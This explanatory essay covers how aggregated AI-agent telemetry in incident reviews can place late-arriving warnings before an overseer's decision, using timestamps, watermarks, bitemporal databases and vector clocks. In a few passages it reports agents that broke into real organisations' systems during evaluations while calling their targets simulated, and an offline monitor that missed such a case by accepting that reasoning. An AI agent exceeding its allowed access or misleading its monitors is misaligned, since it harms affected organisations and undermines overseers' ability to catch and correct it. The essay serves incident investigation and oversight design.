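# How aggregating AI agent telemetry can misrepresent what was known at decision time

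## How an AI agent incident is reviewed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a user's account. Most agents today are built around a large language model. Software called the scaffold passes the model instructions, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Agents sometimes do damage, for example by deleting files or leaking private data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After such an incident, the organisation concerned usually holds a review, in which investigators reconstruct what happened from telemetry, the data that the agent and the systems around it produced about their own operation.

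Reviewers cannot read raw telemetry from a dozen systems side by side, so someone first aggregates it by merging and labelling it, picking out what looks relevant and summarising the rest. Aggregation can place a fact that surfaced after a decision earlier in the timeline than the decision itself, which makes the person who took the decision seem to have ignored a warning that had not yet arrived.

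### What a run leaves behind

A run starts with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a set of tools. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the command, and the output or error message becomes part of the model's next input. This loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times before the model submits a result or hits a limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe runs this way in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They caution that in the benchmark tests they study, the instructions come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can be hard to work out what information the agent had.

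A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's run. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, leaves on a computer's disk. The most informative item was a transcript with one entry per line. Every tool call in it has an identifier, and a later entry with the same identifier holds the output, the time and an error flag, so an examiner can pair each action with its result. But the transcript includes only the reasoning that the model's provider chose to release, which for some leading models is a summary. OpenClaw also does not store the full text that the model received at each step. It keeps separate runtime logs, but a clean-up routine deletes them once they are more than 24 hours old.

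Much of the telemetry in a review comes from outside the trace. For example, a backup system reports a failure, a billing system raises an alert, or a classifier labels a run that has already finished. Each of these systems has its own clock and delay.

### Who watches the agent

The overseer is whoever can approve, question or stop an agent's action, and the decision time is when they approve, ignore or stop it. Sometimes a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw, for example, has a component that holds risky tool calls until someone authorises them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from this kind of approval to a user authorising an agent to act continuously, with nobody looking at the individual steps. In between, the overseer is often an on-call engineer who sees a dashboard of alerts and can step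 in.

The overseer can also be a program. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described live monitors that block an action and offline monitors that scan traces for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It tested both on recordings of earlier break-ins by its own models. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the offline monitors missed one case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that it was in a simulation.

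An overseer rarely sees the whole trace. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user, and the reasoning and tool calls stay on disk. Gruber and Hilgert therefore advise examiners to separate the full transcript from what the user could observe. A reviewer reading the full transcript can easily forget that the user saw only part of it.

### From telemetry to a written account

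A review may start with very little evidence. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) works through a case in which a user of GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, complains that a report contained false information. The analyst gets the complaint, the report, the source code and a log of the agent's research plan, the web pages it fetched and its requests to the language model. The log records the agent's steps but not the program's individual function calls, so the analyst reads the log and then follows the data through the source code.

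*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and argues that the investigator's access limits all four. In its hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant, supplied by another company, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier can inspect the model and its training data, and may be able to trace the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples. The firm has prompts, logs and tool records, so it can partly reconstruct what happened. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the behaviour was harmful and systematic, but cannot say much about why it happened.

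Much of the analysis involves combining many streams of records into one timeline. Shared identifiers link some of the entries. Where they are missing, the examiner has to guess from timestamps. For example, some OpenClaw log entries list the tools available to the model without naming the session, so Gruber and Hilgert assign them to whichever run started just before. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays and inconsistent clocks among the basic technical difficulties of reporting agent incidents.

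A group then meets to review the timeline, which someone may have compiled beforehand or the group may put together on the spot. According to a rather sardonic description in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, the group first discusses how costly or visible the outage was, and only then who did or failed to do what. At many technology companies, the review produces a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the steps to prevent a repeat.

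Such accounts can change as the evidence grows. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that were meant to have no internet access. The search began on 23 July and the earliest incident dated from April, so its traces had existed for months before anyone recognised what they showed. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had described their targets as simulated. Its September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based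 on what Claude said it believed.

What should investigators have in hand? Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, answer under three headings:

- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning, with timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation and access cover the exact version, the history of changes and the settings of the run. In severe cases they extend to access to the model itself, so that investigators can re-run the incident.
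- Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent did with it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after.

Under this proposal, the incident report would include the less sensitive part of the data, and developers would keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. This only works if developers still have the data, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default.

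Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, add items such as the agent's memory reads and writes and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires logs, kept for at least six months, but doesn't prescribe any fields for tool calls. Neither list has a separate item for what an approver's screen displayed at the moment of approval, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to judge the approval.

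### An invented example: the 14:05 approval

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to clean up its cloud storage. The engineer on duty, the overseer, must approve each request on a short summary screen before the agent may delete anything. At 14:05 the overseer approves a clean-up. At 14:06 the agent deletes a storage volume that other teams were also using, along with their data. Later, a reviewer opens the merged log, sorts it by time and finds four warnings listed before the approval.

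| Time in the merged log | Entry | How the entry got there |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | "Destructive" label on the agent's trace | A classifier wrote the label at 14:31 and gave it the time of the run's first step |
| 13:58 | Backup failure | The report reached the central log at 14:20 |
| 14:01 | Agent reads a configuration file that lists the storage as shared | The entry was in the trace and did not appear on the approval screen |
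| 14:03 | Cost alert | The alert was on the overseer's dashboard, among 40 alerts that hour |

By 14:05, only one of the four warnings in the log, the cost alert, had reached the overseer's screen, where it was one of many alerts. The label did not exist yet. The backup had failed, but the report would not reach the central log for another 15 minutes. The overseer might have found the configuration file by opening the trace and scrolling, if the company's tools allowed that and there was some reason to look. Read from top to bottom, however, the log shows four warnings in ten minutes followed by an approval, which makes the overseer look at fault.

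### What the review is for

Whether the late entries matter depends on the question. If the company wants to know why the data was lost, every entry counts, whenever it arrived. The failed backup helps explain why nobody could restore the volume, and it would help just as much if the report had arrived a week later.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three classes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and consist of the agent's training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and consist of the task definition, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate causes of harm, but they result from system and contextual factors. The term "cognitive" doesn't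 imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the invented case, a scaffold that leaves configuration files off the approval screen would be a system factor, and permission to delete shared storage would be a contextual factor. The agent read that the storage was shared and went ahead anyway. This looks like an error of understanding, or perhaps of decision, and the agent's reasoning trace might help to show which. The overseer has no obvious place in the scheme, because its three classes describe the agent and its circumstances. An aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model does have a level for unsafe supervision.

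If the company wants to know whether the overseer decided badly, it must exclude the label and the backup report, because neither warning had arrived when the overseer made the decision. Reviewers can use the approval screen and the dashboard as it stood at 14:05, but they may still disagree about whether a careful person would have opened the trace.

When liability depends on negligence, what the overseer could see at the time matters a great deal, because the dispute will be over what the overseer knew or should have found out. It doesn't matter under a rule that makes the company pay for the harm regardless of fault.

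Some institutions separate prevention from blame. British rules on accident investigation, under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*, make prevention the "sole objective" and exclude apportioning blame or liability. Google asks its staff to write blameless postmortems, which assume that everyone involved "did the right thing with the information they had". I doubt that even a blameless review can ignore what was known at decision time.

 

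Google also wants reviewers to find out why a person or team had incomplete or incorrect information, which requires first establishing what information they had. Reviewers can use evidence from any time to explain the deletion, but they can explain the approval only by what the approver knew when giving it.

Settling the purpose of a review before it starts would help reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues make this their first principle for reading agent logs, because the purpose sets the burden of proof. Someone searching for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, must above all avoid missing one, while someone making a causal claim must also guard against false alarms. There is no agreed purpose yet for agent incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues call the precise goal of incident reporting undefined, listing documentation, reproduction, audit, liability and legal evidence as candidates.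 A timeline that an engineer built to find causes can therefore be reused, unchanged, to judge a person.

### A contaminated record and a biased reader

If the reviewer of the invented case concludes that the overseer should obviously have refused, the fault may lie in the record. The merged log includes information that became visible only after 14:05, so the record is contaminated if the company presents the log as the overseer's view at that time. Training reviewers to be fairer would not help, because four warnings followed by an approval look like negligence even to a scrupulously fair reader.

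A reviewer may also misjudge what was known at decision time when the record is accurate. Even if the record shows only the approval screen and the dashboard as they stood at 14:05, the reviewer still knows that the data is gone. In the meetings that ACM Queue describes, the damage is often discussed first. The cost alert now stands out from the items around it, though it may not have at 14:03. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. More accurate timestamps would not prevent it, because it can occur even when the record has no errors.

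In the invented case, both faults push towards blaming the overseer, so a reviewer can't tell from the harshness of a verdict which fault produced it. The fault in the record is easier to check. For each entry listed above the approval, the reviewer can ask when the overseer could first have seen it, which may differ from the time printed beside it.

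## When an event happened and when it could be seen

In the invented case, the merged log correctly recorded the backup failure at 13:58, but it had no second column to show that the report reached the central log at 14:20.

A log entry can have at least four different times:

- The event time is when something happened, by the clock of the machine where it happened.
- The recording time is when a program wrote the record of it.
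- The arrival time is when the record reached a particular place, such as the central log. A record that passes through three systems has three arrival times.
- The visibility time is the earliest moment at which a given overseer could have seen the record.

| Entry | Event time | Recording time | Arrival time | Visibility time for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destructive" label | 13:55, copied from the run's first step | 14:31 | 14:31 | 14:31 |
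| Backup failure | 13:58 | 13:58 | 14:20 | 14:20 |
| Agent reads configuration file | 14:01 | 14:01 | 14:01 | 14:01, if the overseer could open the trace |
| Cost alert | 14:03 | 14:03 | 14:03 | 14:03 |

The label is harder to date than the other entries. Strictly, its event time is 14:31, when the labelling took place. Dating it by the run is useful because it puts the label next to the run on a timeline, but it also puts the label ten minutes before an approval that it could not have influenced.

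A single time column can show either when an event happened, which helps in finding causes, or when it became visible, which helps in judging the approval. A reviewer who has only the event times can't calculate when the events became visible by adding a standard delay, because the delays here range from zero to 36 minutes.

### Two timestamps in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, so that tools from different makers can exchange it. Its *Logs Data Model* gives each log record two time fields. Timestamp records when the event happened, according to the source's clock, and may be empty if that time is unknown. ObservedTimestamp records when the collection system observed the event.

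The second field was added later. In August 2021, a contributor pointed out that the model had only one timestamp, an optional one for when the event occurred, and asked for another for when it was received (pmm-sumo, 2021, *Log record receipt timestamp*). The maintainers listed the request among the issues they had to settle before declaring the model stable.

ObservedTimestamp records when software first collected a record, not when a person saw it or when it reached later systems. When a program creates its records with OpenTelemetry's own tools, Timestamp and ObservedTimestamp are typically equal. If the company had installed a collector on the backup machine, the collector would have stamped the failure report at 13:58. If a network fault had then held the report back until 14:20, both fields would still read 13:58. A later ObservedTimestamp can therefore reveal a delay, but ObservedTimestamp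 can't establish that a record arrived on time.

Many tools have room for only one time, and OpenTelemetry recommends that they use Timestamp if it is present and ObservedTimestamp otherwise. The resulting column mixes event times with collection times, and a reader cannot tell which is which. *OtlpLogEntryData.cs*, a source file from Microsoft's Aspire dashboard, applies this rule to every log entry and cites OpenTelemetry's advice in a comment. If the classifier in the invented case had filled in both fields, with 13:55 and 14:31, the stored record would have shown the delay, but a dashboard built on this rule would display only 13:55.

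### What the conventions for AI agents leave out

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for the details that an AI application attaches to its telemetry. They are still unsettled. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

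OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists about fifty attributes in current use. They cover the standing instructions, the messages sent to the model in their original order, the retrieved documents, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process). If all of these are recorded, a reviewer could reconstruct what the agent had in front of it at each step, which OpenClaw's transcript does not allow. In practice, the record may have gaps because recording the content is optional and the software may shorten the messages.

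For the overseer, the list has no attribute that records an approval, the contents of a screen, or when a person or a monitor saw anything. The closest attribute measures how long the first piece of a model's response takes to reach the program that made the request. The attributes for an evaluator's verdict, which would suit the "Destructive" label, hold the verdict's name, score, label and explanation. They don't record when the evaluator ran, so a reviewer depends on whatever time the surrounding record has.

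Others have noticed the same gap. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* considers a compliance team that must show that human oversight worked, but would find no attribute for a human approval and nothing to link an approval to the action it authorised. In *Proposal*, GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asked for a standard event to mark a decision that was evaluated and deliberately not carried out. Leaving out such decisions can be unfair to overseers. If the engineer on duty had refused nine risky clean-ups that morning, the standard fields would have no place for the refusals, and the reviewer would see only the approval that went wrong.

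A company does not have to wait for the standard. The log data model accepts any extra attributes a team defines, so the approval software could record what it displayed, to whom and when.

### Late data and watermarks

*The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes an approach developed at Google for handling delay when computing running totals from data that never stops arriving. One of its examples is a video service that bills advertisers for the minutes people watch. Some people watch offline, and if a viewer takes a phone into the wilderness, the service can't know when the viewing data will arrive.

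Akidau and colleagues distinguish event time, when an event happened, from processing time, when a given stage of the system observes it. An event's processing time is different at every stage, but its event time essentially never changes. An incident reviewer asking when a record arrived therefore needs to specify the stage.

The engineers also need to estimate how complete the data is. They use a watermark, a moving marker in event time up to which everything should have arrived. Akidau, Begoli and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems*, define it formally. Let e(i) be the event time of record i and p(i) its processing time. A watermark is a function w that takes a processing time and returns an event time, under three conditions:

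- w never moves backwards.
- w(p(i)) < e(i) for every record i, so no record arrives from a period that the watermark has already passed.
- w has no upper limit, so it eventually passes every event.

For the backup failure, the second condition gives w(14:20) < 13:58. Since w never decreases, w(14:05) must also be earlier than 13:58. A correct watermark on the approval screen would have shown the overseer that the log was complete only up to some point before 13:58. If the label counts as an event of 13:55, the watermark must also have been earlier than 13:55.

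No real system could have worked this out at 14:05, because nothing in the data indicated that a classifier would write a label 26 minutes later and backdate it. Most watermarks in use are therefore estimates. A watermark can move too fast, so that some records, which engineers call late data, arrive behind it. It can also move too slowly, because a single delayed record may hold it back for the whole system.

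*The Dataflow Model* gives an example of late data changing a published total. The system adds up values in two-minute windows of event time. When the watermark passes the end of the window from 12:00 to 12:02, the system has received one value for it, 5, and publishes a total of 5. A value of 9 then arrives for the same window, and the system publishes a new total of 14. Anyone who used the total between the two publications would have seen 5.

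A setting determines whether a reviewer can later find the 5. The system may publish only the new value, 9, and leave readers to add it to the 5. It may publish the total, 14, as a refinement, which the receiving database usually writes over the 5. Or it may publish a retraction of the 5, followed by the 14. Engineers added retractions to keep later calculations correct, but a database that stores them also preserves the figure people had at the time.

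Delay also affects what an empty screen means. Akidau, Begoli and their co-authors describe an alarm for unusually low traffic, which cannot distinguish a real drop from delayed data without some measure of how complete the data is. At 14:05 a panel listing backup failures would have been empty, and the overseer might reasonably have taken that as a good sign. The merged log dates the failure to 13:58, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the panel was still empty at 14:05.

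### Two kinds of time in a database

Database researchers had met the same problem by the 1980s. Richard Snodgrass and others distinguished valid time, the period during which a statement is true of the world, from transaction time, the period during which the database contains it. A database that records both is bitemporal. Snodgrass led the design of a query language for such databases, and in the 1990s its supporters tried to get a version into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. That attempt failed, but a later one led to the temporal features in the 2011 edition of the standard, SQL:2011.

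The vocabularies line up roughly as follows. Akidau and colleagues draw the equivalence for the last three rows.

| Field | When it happened or held true | When the system had it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry logs | Timestamp | ObservedTimestamp |
| Stream processing | Event time | Processing time |
| Temporal databases | Valid time | Transaction time |
| SQL:2011 | Application time | System time |

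All four stop at the system. None has a column for the person who was supposed to be watching it.

A bitemporal database can correct a record without erasing the earlier version. Suppose an inventory lists a storage volume as belonging to one team. On 10 June someone discovers that two teams have shared it since 1 March, and corrects the entry. An ordinary database replaces the old owner with the new ones. A bitemporal database keeps the old entry, marked as the accepted record until 10 June, and adds a new one, valid from 1 March and accepted from 10 June. It can then show that two teams were using the volume on 1 May and that the inventory listed only one on that date.

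### The decision-time record

With these distinctions, the record that a fair reviewer needs has a short definition. Write v(o, r) for the visibility time of record r for overseer o, and let it be infinite if o could never have seen r. For a decision at time t, the decision-time record is

D(o, t) = { r : v(o, r) ≤ t }

The merged log, read from the top down to the approval, gives a different set. With e(r) for event time, that set is

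E(t) = { r : e(r) ≤ t }

If someone presents E(t) as the overseer's view, the hindsight contamination is the set of records in E(t) that the overseer could not see until after t.

A database can return the decision-time record if it has a table of every version of every entry, with a column for when each version became visible to the overseer:

```sql
SELECT entry, version, event_time
FROM   log_versions
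WHERE  visible_from <= '14:05'
ORDER  BY event_time;
```

This is an as-of query, which returns the data as it stood at an earlier time. Filtering on visible_from excludes the label and the backup failure, leaving the agent's reading of the configuration file and the cost alert, whereas filtering on event_time would return all four warnings. The overseer could have retrieved both remaining warnings by 14:05, if the company's tools let an approver open the trace of a running agent, but only the cost alert was on display. Timestamps can't show whether the overseer noticed it.

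The result depends on who the overseer o is, so "what was known at 14:05" has no definite meaning until someone names the overseer. An automated monitor that reads each step of the trace as the agent takes it, but has no access to billing, would have had the configuration file and not the cost alert. An engineer with the backup system's console open might have seen the failure at 13:58.

SQL:2011 has a built-in form of the query, FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF followed by a time, but it differs from the definition in two ways. It uses the time the database stored the row, which may be earlier than the time the overseer had permission to read it. It also returns a snapshot, whereas the decision-time record is cumulative. If an alert appeared at 13:50 and someone cleared it at 14:00, a snapshot of 14:05 would omit it, even though the overseer had ten minutes to see it.

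Timestamps also have limited precision. When a warning arrives two seconds before an approval, a small disagreement between two clocks could reverse the recorded order of the two events. The late warnings in the example arrived 15 and 26 minutes after the decision, so no plausible clock error would change which came first.

### When the old version is gone

The query is only as good as its visible_from column, and ordinary maintenance can ruin that column.

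One problem is that a later correction can replace what the overseer saw. Suppose we add to the invented case that the billing system gave the 14:03 cost alert the severity "notice", then recalculated the costs at 14:40, after the deletion, and raised the severity to "critical". If the log keeps both versions, the query returns "notice", which is what the screen displayed. If the billing system overwrote the entry but left its times unchanged, the query wrongly shows a critical alert on the overseer's screen two minutes before the approval. The entry passes every check on its timing, even though its content is from 14:40. This is worse than a misplaced label because it corrupts the one warning the overseer really had.

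The error can also favour the overseer. If the overwriting had reset the entry's times to 14:40, the query would omit the cost alert, and the approver would seem to have been shown no warning.

Backfills, in which old records are loaded into a system after the fact, can cause problems on a larger scale. Suppose a company changes its log database a week after the deletion and loads the old records into the new one. An as-of query for 14:05 can then mislead in two ways, and the output looks ordinary in both cases. If the new database stamps each row with the date of loading, the query returns nothing. If the engineer who writes the loading script copies the event times into the empty column, the query returns all four warnings.

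Akidau, Bradshaw and their co-authors mention a shortcut with a similar risk. Where true event times are missing or unimportant, a system can treat the arrival time as the event time, so no data is ever late. This would happen to work well for judging the 14:05 approval, since the backup failure would appear at 14:20. But it would mislead an engineer trying to explain the data loss, because the backup would seem to have failed after the deletion.

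A reviewer who suspects that a record was overwritten can look for copies of the earlier version elsewhere, such as in an alert email or a chat screenshot. But if the only copy was overwritten, no query can recover the earlier version from it.

### Judging the Federal Reserve on data it did not have

The clearest measurement of how much this can matter comes from economics, where statisticians revise their figures for years and the old versions often survive. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) compared judgements of US interest-rate policy based on revised figures with judgements based on the figures policymakers had at the time. The method and the numbers that follow are from the working-paper version, Orphanides (1997).

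The yardstick was a formula that the economist John Taylor had proposed in 1993:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

R is the recommended federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans, which the Federal Reserve steers. π is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. Taylor had shown that the formula tracked actual policy surprisingly well from 1987 to 1992. Commentators then began to use it to judge whether policy had been too loose or too tight.

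The Federal Reserve could not have followed the formula as Taylor computed it, because the first output figures for a quarter appear in the month after it ends and are revised for a long time afterward. Estimates of sustainable output are especially poor around the start and end of recessions, when policymakers most need them.

Orphanides tracked the versions with a notation that amounts to a bitemporal database. In X(t|t+i), the first index is the quarter that the estimate of X describes, and the second is the quarter in which that estimate was available. For the real-time figures, X(t|t), he used the Greenbook, which contains the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each meeting of the committee that sets rates, and which becomes public after five years. He then ran Taylor's formula twice for 1987 to 1992, once on the Greenbook figures and once on the figures as they stood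 in late 1994.

The output gap averaged −1.25% in the real-time data and −0.23% in the revised data. Because the formula multiplies the gap by 0.5, this difference alone made the recommended rate about half a percentage point lower on average in real time. The two recommendations differed much more in some quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points for the difference and a maximum close to 2.

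The formula also lost much of its apparent accuracy. The gap between its recommendation and the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.52 points on revised data and 0.68 on real-time data. The rate's quarterly changes had a standard deviation of 0.54, so an observer in those years would have predicted the rate better by assuming it would not change.

On revised data, the Federal Reserve kept its rate below the formula's recommendation in 1992. Some observers defended this as a sensible response to "financial headwinds", special difficulties that the formula ignores. But on the data available in 1992, the rate was above the recommendation all year. There was no leniency for headwinds to explain, and allowing for them would only have made policy look tighter still. The results differ because the recovery looked considerably weaker in 1992 than it did after several rounds of revision. The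 recession had ended in March 1991, but the body that dates US recessions did not announce this until December 1992.

Waiting a few months would not have solved the problem. Over the year after the quarter in which policymakers had to act, revisions to the formula's recommendation for that quarter had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, and one was 1.7 points.

Revised data also gave a misleading picture of how the policymakers reasoned. Orphanides estimated which figures the Federal Reserve seemed to respond to. With real-time data, formulas based on forecasts three or four quarters ahead described its decisions better than formulas based on current conditions. The revised data largely hid this pattern. Incident reviewers would make a similar mistake if they inferred an engineer's priorities from data the engineer couldn't see at the time.

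The comparison with agent incidents is limited because the Federal Reserve mostly faced numbers that later changed, whereas in the 14:05 case records were missing. The Greenbook is also an unusually good record of what decision-makers had before them, but Orphanides warns that the staff's forecasts may not match the committee's own views.

Orphanides later applied the argument to the 1970s, when US inflation was high and many economists blamed weak policy. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) found that Taylor's formula, applied to the data published at the time, would have recommended interest rates similar to the actual ones. Orphanides (2002) argued that the decade's policy decisions could be reconciled with a modern, systematic and forward-looking approach. On this account, policymakers used a respectable method, but their estimates of the output gap turned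 out to be badly wrong.

That conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends the formula today, because it would mean that a good rule had produced the worst inflation of the post-war period. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) therefore reopened the question in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*. They accepted that policy should be judged on real-time data, but built their own estimates of the gap from research on unemployment that economists had published during the 1970s. The disagreement was now about which of the estimates available at the time should count as the one policymakers had.

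## Which events came before the decision

Reviewers of an agent incident can't always tell which of two events came first, because the records come from several machines, each with its own clock. Economists who re-examined the Federal Reserve's decisions didn't have this problem, since they knew which quarter each estimate belonged to. The usual remedy for agent records is to merge the logs and sort them by timestamp. But sorting puts every entry before or after every other, even when nobody observed the order of two entries and it can't be determined from the evidence.

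### Clocks that disagree

Computers synchronize their clocks by exchanging messages over the network, often with a protocol called NTP. According to Barking Iguana's *Time Is Wrong Everywhere All at Once*, a well-configured machine stays within a few milliseconds of standard time. The post gives the example of one server that receives an order at 14:00:00.003 and another that processes a cancellation at 14:00:00.001. A log merged by timestamp would put the cancellation first. But if the first server's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead of the second's, the order actually came first.

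A clock error of a few milliseconds rarely matters when a person takes half a minute to approve a request, but it can matter when the overseer is a program that must block an action in a fraction of a second. If a machine's clock synchronisation has failed, the error may be much larger.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, suggests treating a timestamp as an interval. If a clock is wrong by at most ε, a reading of t means that the event happened somewhere between t − ε and t + ε. Event A then certainly preceded event B only if

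t(A) + ε < t(B) − ε

so the two readings must differ by more than 2ε. With clocks accurate to three seconds, a warning stamped 14:04:58 and an approval stamped 14:05:00 could have happened in either order. Skew can also make a policy event appear later than the action that depended on it. In an incident log, an authorised deletion might seem to come before its own approval.

*Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) gives a similar condition for the chains of machines that run AI models. Timestamps reliably show the order of cause and effect only while the largest error between any two clocks is smaller than the shortest gap between a cause and its effect. In the paper's tests, wrong orderings appeared abruptly as the clock error grew, though testing smaller increases in error might have revealed a gradual change. A company could therefore rely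 on sorted logs for months before a slightly larger error reversed some entries without warning.

Many entries also have identical timestamps. *eST² Miner* (2025), a paper on reconstructing business processes from event logs, cites two benchmark logs in which 87% and 5% of events have the same timestamp as the event before them. Sorting software still has to put one of the tied events first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that merges the logs of a computer's processor cores by timestamp and breaks ties by core number. The paper notes that the tie-break implies no causal link, but a reader of the merged log would see only that one entry comes above the other.

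Security tools often depend on sorted logs without stating how accurate the clocks must be. *SoK* (October 2026), a survey of tools that detect intrusions from a computer's own logs, tabulates their assumptions about time. It lists no assumption about clocks for FLASH, which sorts events by timestamp, or for R-CAID, which orders its causal paths by timestamp. OCR-APT, which uses a language model to assemble an account from time-ordered fragments, rounds timestamps to whole seconds and gives no bound on clock error.

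### The happened-before relation

Even perfect clocks would not show whether word of an event had reached the overseer. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. The system consists of processes, and each process produces its events one after another. An agent, a monitor and the overseer's approval software can each count as a process. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if one of three rules applies:

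- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of the same message.
- There is some event c such that a → c and c → b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that no chain of local steps and messages leads from one to the other. Concurrent events can be minutes apart by the clock, but neither could have influenced the other. Lamport compares happened-before to the ordering of events in special relativity, which is defined by the messages that could be sent, whereas happened-before counts only the messages that processes actually sent.

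Happened-before is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of events unordered. Sorting a log ranks every pair, which creates a total order. Lamport calls the total order "somewhat arbitrary" because the events determine only the partial order.

Reviewers can also use the relation to check the logs. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) orders the records of several organisations by combining the sequence within each log with the pairing of sent and received messages. If a log is faulty, the combined order can be circular. Suppose an agent's log lists an approval arriving before the agent requested it. The message rule places the request before the approval, but the agent's log places it after, so the reviewer knows that something in the records is out of order.

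### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

Suppose the company in the invented case also runs a live monitor that reads each step of the agent's trace. The agent adds the shared volume to its deletion list, a risky step, and then requests approval. The monitor flags this, but the flag waits 20 seconds in a queue and takes another 25 seconds to reach the overseer, who has already approved the request by then.

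| Event | Machine's clock | Lamport clock | Vector clock (agent, monitor, overseer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the risky step | 14:04:10 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| Agent sends the approval request | 14:04:20 | 2 | (2,0,0) |
| Overseer receives the request | 14:04:21 | 3 | (2,0,1) |
| Monitor flags the risky step | 14:04:30 | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| Monitor sends the flag | 14:04:50 | 3 | (1,2,0) |
| Overseer approves | 14:05:00 | 4 | (2,0,2) |
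| Overseer receives the flag | 14:05:15 | 5 | (2,2,3) |

The table treats taking the risky step and sending its record to the monitor as one event. It also treats the monitor's receipt of that record and its decision to flag the step as one event.

A Lamport clock is a counter that each process increases between events and attaches to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If a → b, then a always has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not prove that a → b. In the table, the approval request and the flag are both numbered 2, and the approval is numbered 4. The request happened before the approval and the flag did not, but a reviewer with only these numbers cannot tell the two cases apart.

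No other way of giving each event a single number would fix this, by an argument adapted from Lamport. If a smaller number always meant "happened before", concurrent events would need equal numbers. The flag is concurrent with both the overseer's receipt of the request and the approval, so all three would need the same number. But the receipt happened before the approval, so its number must be smaller.

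*Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* (Fidge, 1988) replaced the single number with a list of counters, one for each process. Friedemann Mattern proposed nearly the same method at about the same time, and engineers now call it a vector clock. In the common version, whose receiving rule differs slightly from Fidge's, a process adds one to its own entry at each event and attaches the whole list to every message. On receiving a message, it takes the larger of the two values in each position and then adds one to its own entry. When the flag reaches the overseer, (2,0,2) and (1,2,0) combine to (2,2,2), and the overseer then adds one to its own entry, giving (2,2,3).

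Event a happened before event b exactly when their vectors differ and no entry of a's vector is larger than the matching entry of b's. The risky step, (1,0,0), happened before the approval, (2,0,2). The flag, (1,1,0), has a smaller first entry than the approval but a larger second one, so the two are concurrent, even though the flag's clock reading is 30 seconds earlier.

Fidge objected to total orders because each is only one of many equally valid orderings. The messages in this example allow ten orderings of the seven events, and the flag comes before the approval in nine of them. In all ten, the overseer receives the flag after approving.

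### Snapshots and consistent cuts

Dashboards have a related problem because they combine readings that different systems took at different moments. In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) compare combining such readings to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one photograph, so several photographers must take pictures at slightly different times and piece them together.

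"Distributed Snapshots" (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes two processes that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose an observer records the first process while it holds the token, then records the connection between the processes while the token is in transit. The combined record shows two tokens. If the observer instead records the connection before the token leaves and the first process afterwards, the combined record shows none. Both records describe states that the system was never in.

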